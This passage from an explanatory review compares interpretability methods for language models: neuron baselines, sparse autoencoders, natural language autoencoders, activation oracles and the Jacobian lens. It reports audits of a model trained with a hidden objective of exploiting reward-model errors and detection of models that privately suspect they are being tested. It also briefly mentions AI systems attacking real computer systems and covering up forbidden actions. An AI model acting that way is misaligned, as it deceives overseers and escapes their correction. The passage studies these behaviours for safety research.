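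faithfulness = (m with only the kept units − m with none) / (m with all units − m with none)

For example, if the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged out and 3.8 with only the chosen units kept, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging out the chosen units and checking that the preference disappeared.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's compressed output as the neuron baseline. Later layers can read any direction in that output equally well, so its individual entries have no special status. In the longer list that the MLP computes before compressing it, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual entries. Switching to the longer list made the sets of units about 100 times smaller, though SAE latents still did somewhat better. A more accurate way of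 estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results. Arora and colleagues also tried the new estimate on the SAEs, where it helped slightly or not at all.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and even a small set of units may be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

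### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up Cammarata's essay in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a small rise in loss from an SAE can hide a large drop in ability. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the remaining 0.3 is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.15, roughly as DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022. A rise of 2.9% adds 0.058, which increases the avoidable part by 19%. The pruned model then predicts text about as well as one trained with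 a third of the compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a single good SAE at one layer usually did much more damage, leaving a model equivalent to one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. By that standard the neurons do well, but they are less sparse than a typical dictionary. In a layer that uses 4,000 neurons per token, the surviving 7.8% would be 312, whereas most of the SAEs described earlier have 20 to 160 active latents.

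Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo.
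- **Synthesis.** Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is the weakest of the three because random text contains few near-misses, which is also a problem when testing SAE labels. Simulation is better evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. It covers only strong activations, but the researchers found that neurons have most of their influence there.

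The earlier experiments with frozen SAEs and random networks showed that a unit can easily get a good readability score, so neurons need the same controls. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their headline results include no figure for these baselines and no score for an SAE on the same model. These results therefore cannot show that neurons are easier to describe than latents.

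In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but argued that the results depend heavily on the text used for testing. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so the writer wanted tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The writer also wanted descriptions to reveal more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

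Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has a commercial interest here too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, it also held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also built products on SAEs. It has deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, according to a February 2026 notice on the page for its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, independently reached a compatible result.

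### What neurons would save

If neurons are good enough, nobody has to train a dictionary, search for the right width and sparsity, or store activations for training. Neurons also avoid the problem of different seeds producing different dictionaries, since everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons and can share labels for them.

Neurons still need labels, and in the single-layer Gemma example labelling cost more than training. That layer has 9,216 neurons, an eighth of the dictionary's 73,728 latents. At $5.67 per 1,000 descriptions, the 2024 price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing both poles of every neuron would cost about $105, compared with $420 for the latents. But Tigges and colleagues used agents that run experiments. At the highest agent price in the cost section, $125 per 1,000, the same job would cost $2,300, far more than the $24 of GPU time saved on training. The training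 saving would be much larger for a project the size of Gemma Scope.

Neurons also don't cover everything an SAE can read. They show what the MLP blocks compute, whereas an SAE on the activation between layers also reads what the attention blocks have added. An SAE may also have one latent for a concept that many neurons build up together and no single neuron represents.

### Natural language autoencoders

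Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructs activations, but it does so from text instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several Claude models at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from, produces an activation from that explanation.

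Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first finetuned both on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then repeated four steps:

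1. Record an activation x from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write explanations t of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into an activation R(t), and compute the error ‖x − R(t)‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with low errors.

Explained variance rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. As with an SAE, no term in the error requires the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The final version also penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check whether the explanations contained hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the NLA was mostly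 using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The explanations have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it, which made the researchers suspect the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

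NLAs also invent details. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text, and another, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. An SAE has less room for this kind of error because it computes its latents almost linearly from the activation, while the verbalizer is a full language model that can draw its own inferences.

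### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent the hidden-objective audit's model, which exploits errors in reward models. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploit such errors. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the invented documents about those errors.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without either succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

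Three choices favoured the NLA. Its two halves began as copies of the model under investigation, whose weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, while the SAE was trained from scratch. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a signal for reward-model errors, and NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention the errors. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. Starting from the model's weights is a legitimate advantage, since any auditor with those weights could do the same, but an auditor would not normally know the best layer.

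Simple search was enough for agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. They usually queried "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did raise the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, because those agents tended to look in the wrong part of it.

The NLA's other main use so far is to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Its explanations indicated this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The measure changed as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic. They acknowledge that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might detect the same thing. Either would need far less compute, so it matters that they were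 not compared with the NLA.

### What an NLA costs

Joint training of the NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the finetuning on summaries. A single-layer SAE for the same model would take about 110 A100-hours, scaling up from the earlier example, so the NLA takes at least five times as many GPU-hours, and on faster chips.

NLAs and SAEs differ much more in the computation needed to run them. An NLA explanation has about 500 tokens, and each token takes roughly one pass through the model. In the Gemma-2-2B example, computing every SAE latent took 6.5% of a pass. Relative to the size of the model, reading one activation with an NLA therefore takes over 7,000 times as much computation as reading it with an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use an NLA to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and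 they rule out using NLAs on every token while a model trains. An SAE or a linear probe could be used for both.

An NLA can still be worth its cost in an audit. Suppose each investigation costs $100. Each success then costs about $3,300 at a 3% success rate and about $770 at 13%. If the NLA takes 576 GPU-hours at $3 each, or about $1,700, it pays for itself by the sixth investigation of the same model. This estimate leaves out the finetuning stage and the cost of running the NLA, and assumes that the success rates for one planted flaw hold for others.

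### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

Researchers make an activation oracle by finetuning a language model to answer questions about activations. They train it on questions such as "What language is this text in?", whose answers are known from the surrounding text. In AuditBench, activation oracles did better than SAEs but worse than scaffolded prompting. An oracle's answers are more focused than an NLA's explanations, but the user has to know what to ask, and the question itself can suggest an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and an oracle gave a confident but made-up reason for one of the answers of the model being studied. Starting from a trained NLA improved their oracles, but first training a model to reproduce the text preceding an activation often worked about as well and took less compute.

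The Jacobian lens reads activations without a second language model. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which here measure how small changes in a middle layer's activation affect what the model computes later. Averaging these matrices over many positions in a text gives one linear map per layer, which translates an activation into a list of tokens. For example, when a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin".

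Some positions have very noisy slopes, which distort the average. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the lens in an Anthropic update. It groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. On problems with a known intermediate step, it found that step more reliably than the original lens. They describe the work as preliminary, and they compared the new version with other lenses, not SAEs.

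| | What must be trained | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A dictionary for each layer | Values of labelled latents | Reconstruction, label tests, steering |
| Neurons | Nothing | Values of labelled neurons | Label tests, removing neurons |
| NLA | Two copies of the model | A paragraph | Reconstruction, facts in the text, other tools |
| Activation oracle | One copy of the model | An answer to a question | Questions with known answers |
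| Jacobian lens | Nothing, or a few weights | A list of tokens | Problems with known steps |

### What the laboratories chose

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own poor results and those of other groups in probing, steering and unlearning. They kept SAEs for investigating mysterious behaviour, and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

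In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team set out a broader programme called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers pick a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and design new ones only when those fail. The team said it had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and had learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. It cited Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness as a case where a steering vector from one pair of prompts was the best method, although Anthropic's own results did not settle whether it was.

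The team released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year as both announcements. The release can be consistent with them, because improving SAE designs is worthwhile only if better designs make a large difference, whereas a public set of SAEs with existing designs can be useful to many people in small ways.

Anthropic changed its priorities later and for other reasons. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden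 actions, and someone has to find out why. Both reasons would apply even if SAEs worked perfectly.

DeepMind's decision is somewhat stronger evidence against SAEs because it rested partly on experiments. But those experiments are already part of the evidence, so treating the decision as a further negative result would count them twice. Laboratories also choose projects based on their staff, their deadlines and what other groups are doing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the pragmatic programme, argues that judging interpretability by its performance against simple baselines favours methods that improve a score over those that produce understanding. It counts NLAs as a failure on both grounds, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation.

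Anthropic's researchers have used SAEs to make up for that weakness. When a rigged calculator returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 still reported the correct answer, 491, and the NLA's output suggested that the model had computed it in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing the effects of SAE latents, and found that a latent for "ends in 91" had been active since the model processed the question.
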